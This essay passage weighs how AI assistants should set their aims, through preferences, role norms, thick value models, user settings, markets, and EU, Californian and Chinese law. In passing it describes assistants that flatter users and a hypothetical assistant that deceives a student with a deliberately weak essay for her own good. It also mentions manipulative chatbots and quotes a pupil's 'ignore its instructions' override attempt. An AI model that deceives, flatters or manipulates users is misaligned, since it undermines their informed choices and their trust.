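The objection to utility functions is clearest when people can't trade one value against another. Suppose the nurse can't decide between a year of study and a year abroad with her sister, and an extra £100 for studying doesn't settle it. If she valued the two exactly equally, it would, so no pair of numbers describes her preferences. A utility function also often scores only the final outcome, and so misses part of what the student may want. She will have a finished essay whoever writes it, but she may want to have written it herself. A designer can include who wrote the essay in the score, but only after realising that it matters.

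Defenders of expected utility reply that the nurse's indecision leaves her open to exploitation. She might swap her place on the course for the year abroad, then swap the year abroad for the same course with a £100 fee. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her £100 worse off. She can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people and machines can avoid exploitation without ranking everything on one scale. A man who consistently prefers tormenting his neighbour can still satisfy expected utility theory, so the theory can't be all that an AI system needs.

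They accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value for another, such as planning a route by weighing tolls against time. The method is a problem for an assistant that someone uses for everything, as the nurse's changing ratings show. The assistant must serve some version of her, and her preferences don't determine which one.

Combining many people's preferences can give them a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose a company asks users to rate from 0 to 10 how much they want finished essays instead of coaching, and sets one policy by the average. A user whose true answer is 6 can sometimes bring the average closer to 6 by answering 10. Combined ratings can also mix different judgments, because a rater's choice of one reply over another doesn't show whether it seemed more honest or was just more likeable.

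### Norms that come with a role

The proposed alternative is to align each system with standards suited to its social role, and to have the people it affects negotiate them. Comparing three roles shows how much the right answer varies.

| Role | Request | What a good one does | Who else has a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | The answer to a homework problem | Gives a hint and asks for the next step | Classmates, the school |
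| Doctor | Antibiotics for a cold | Explains why they won't help and declines, but accepts a refusal of treatment | Other patients, who suffer if bacteria become resistant |
| Search tool | Essays on the First World War | Shows the best matches without asking whether she should read them | The writers and publishers |

On this view, a tutor should help users develop and a search tool should give them what they want now, so neither aim is right for AI in general. Setting the aim by role also answers much of the objection to paternalism, because a student who signs up for a tutor has asked for someone who won't just hand her the answer. A search engine that hid essays from her for her own good would be overstepping.

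In current products, a developer's instructions usually set the model's role. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor for a pupil aged about 14 and tells it to give only hints. The pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI approves a reply that keeps giving hints, because the developer's instruction outranks the pupil's. This gives the tutor a stable role, but OpenAI and the developer wrote the norms without negotiating them with the pupil.

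A general assistant has a harder job, because it may act as tutor, doctor and search tool within an hour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. But two people could accept that ideal and still disagree about the essay, if one thinks a good assistant does as asked and the other thinks it looks after the client's long-term interests. Companion chatbots have a harder job still, because their role is too new to have established professional norms.

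Established roles can also have bad norms. In 1961, Donald Oken found that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, when Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the question, 97% preferred to tell them. An AI doctor that followed its profession's norms in 1961 would have hidden the diagnosis, and a system that only copies norms won't help improve them.

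A preferentist can also ask what the parties to a negotiation would bring to it besides their preferences. The best reply is that agreeing on a rule is different from adding up wants. The student might want the essay tonight and still accept, when discussing rules with her classmates and teachers, that tutors shouldn't write essays. This reply seems right, but it depends on a negotiation that rarely happens. Someone would have to decide who takes part and what to do when parents, pupils and companies disagree.

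### Thicker accounts of what people value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes recording what people care about in "thick" models of value. Preference rankings and utility functions are thin because they leave out why someone prefers something. Plain text can include the reasons, but it does little to help a system tell a lasting value from a passing wish or a slogan. A thick model would have enough structure to do that and to apply a value to cases nobody has discussed. The paper applies the idea to institutions as well as AI, because an assistant that serves its company perfectly can still do harm if the company's goals are bad for people.

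An earlier study by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), shows how the process might start. A chatbot interviewed people about what an assistant should attend to in a difficult conversation, such as one with a girl considering an abortion, and turned their answers into short descriptions of values. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network. Of the 500 American participants, 89% felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the result fair even if the group didn't judge their own value the wisest.

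For the student, such a record might include the value "finding out what I think by arguing it through", which explains more than her choice of coaching on Sunday. It would help an assistant infer that she might happily let it format her footnotes. But people can feel well represented by a process that records their values inaccurately, and asking which change makes someone wiser already favours growth. The approach is more promising for asking people about their values than for deciding whose values take priority.

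### Leaving it to users

Letting users set the aim is the simplest way to avoid choosing it for them. Laukkonen and colleagues want users to write their own goals, and companies already offer some ways to do this. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions, switch study mode on and off, or pick a personality, including one called "Candid". These choices reach the model as text added to the conversation, so they work only within the limits that the company and any app developer have set.

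Few people change default settings. In a study of an American company's pension scheme, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) found that 86% of employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up, though both groups were free to choose. If people treat an assistant's settings the same way, whoever picks the default sets the aim for most users, and the option to change it mainly serves those who care enough to use it.

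Some people choose the harder option when they get a clear offer. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who got the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't get it. The smokers who declined weren't necessarily content to keep smoking, since some may have doubted that they could keep the commitment. If an assistant offered students a no-essays rule, most might similarly decline, while a minority might benefit a good deal.

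What people say they want also depends on when they are asked. Many of the students who told RAND that AI harms critical thinking were using it for homework. Such a student might want the assistant to coach by default early in the term, but to write an essay on request later. Storing the user's long-term goals in the assistant's memory is one way to respect both wishes, and OpenAI's resignation example depends on this kind of memory.

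Stored goals go out of date. If a person has a 5% chance each month of giving up a goal, the chance that she still holds it after a year is 0.95¹², or about 54%. An assistant that acted on a year-old goal without checking would be wrong almost half the time. It should let her see and delete what it has stored, and ask whether she still holds an old goal before acting on it.

Competition between products is a good test of a company's aim where people can judge the result, as with translation, because a company that misjudges its users will lose them. With flattery, people tend to pick the product that is worse for them, as most participants did in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. When users complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it warmer within about a week, though it said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A company whose chatbot refused to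 write essays would lose students before it could show them any benefit.

When the buyer of an AI product isn't its user, competition serves the buyer's preferences. A school choosing an AI maths tutor can compare exam results, and it isn't tempted, as a student doing homework late at night might be, by a tutor that just gives the answers. Schools and parents may therefore create more demand for development-centred AI than students do.

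### What the law requires

Laws can bind every company, so a company that follows them doesn't lose users to competitors that don't. So far, laws mostly forbid certain harms and leave open whether AI should serve what people want now or what they could become.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The main ban, in Article 5, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if all of these are true:

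- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Another clause bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where they distort behaviour and risk significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

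The ban presupposes that people should be able to make informed decisions, which both sides accept. Because of its harm condition, it covers few of the cases they disagree about. An assistant that writes a deliberately dull essay to make the student revise her own deceives her and changes her decision, but hardly causes significant harm. Praising her weak draft would probably fall outside the ban too. There would be a much stronger case for applying it to a chatbot that manipulated a gambler into losing his savings.

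California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person could think it is human. They must also have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. They must also remind that user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

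The law largely treats adults as able to look after themselves once they know what they are talking to. It puts their preferences first, subject to minimum safety requirements, and gives minors more protection. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that clause, the one that dealt with engagement directly. The remaining rules are easy to check but may not do much. The heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged under half an hour a day, so a reminder after three hours would miss many people who are becoming dependent in shorter sessions.

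China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, reflect a different view of the state's role. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would have to offer an easy way to leave and couldn't obstruct users who wanted to stop.

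As drafted, these rules protect adults' ties with other people even when those adults would rather talk to a chatbot. They come closer to a public standard of well-being than anything in the European or Californian laws, though they don't require AI to make anyone more skilled or independent. They would also cover the man who talks to a companion for half an hour every night, whose sessions would not trigger a timer.

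To find users who are unhealthily attached to a chatbot, the provider has to monitor how users feel and judge whether their attachment is healthy. China's draft rules also told providers to train their systems on data consistent with "core socialist values". A government that can require an assistant to look after people's development can also say what they should develop into, and citizens who disagree can't change governments as easily as chatbots.
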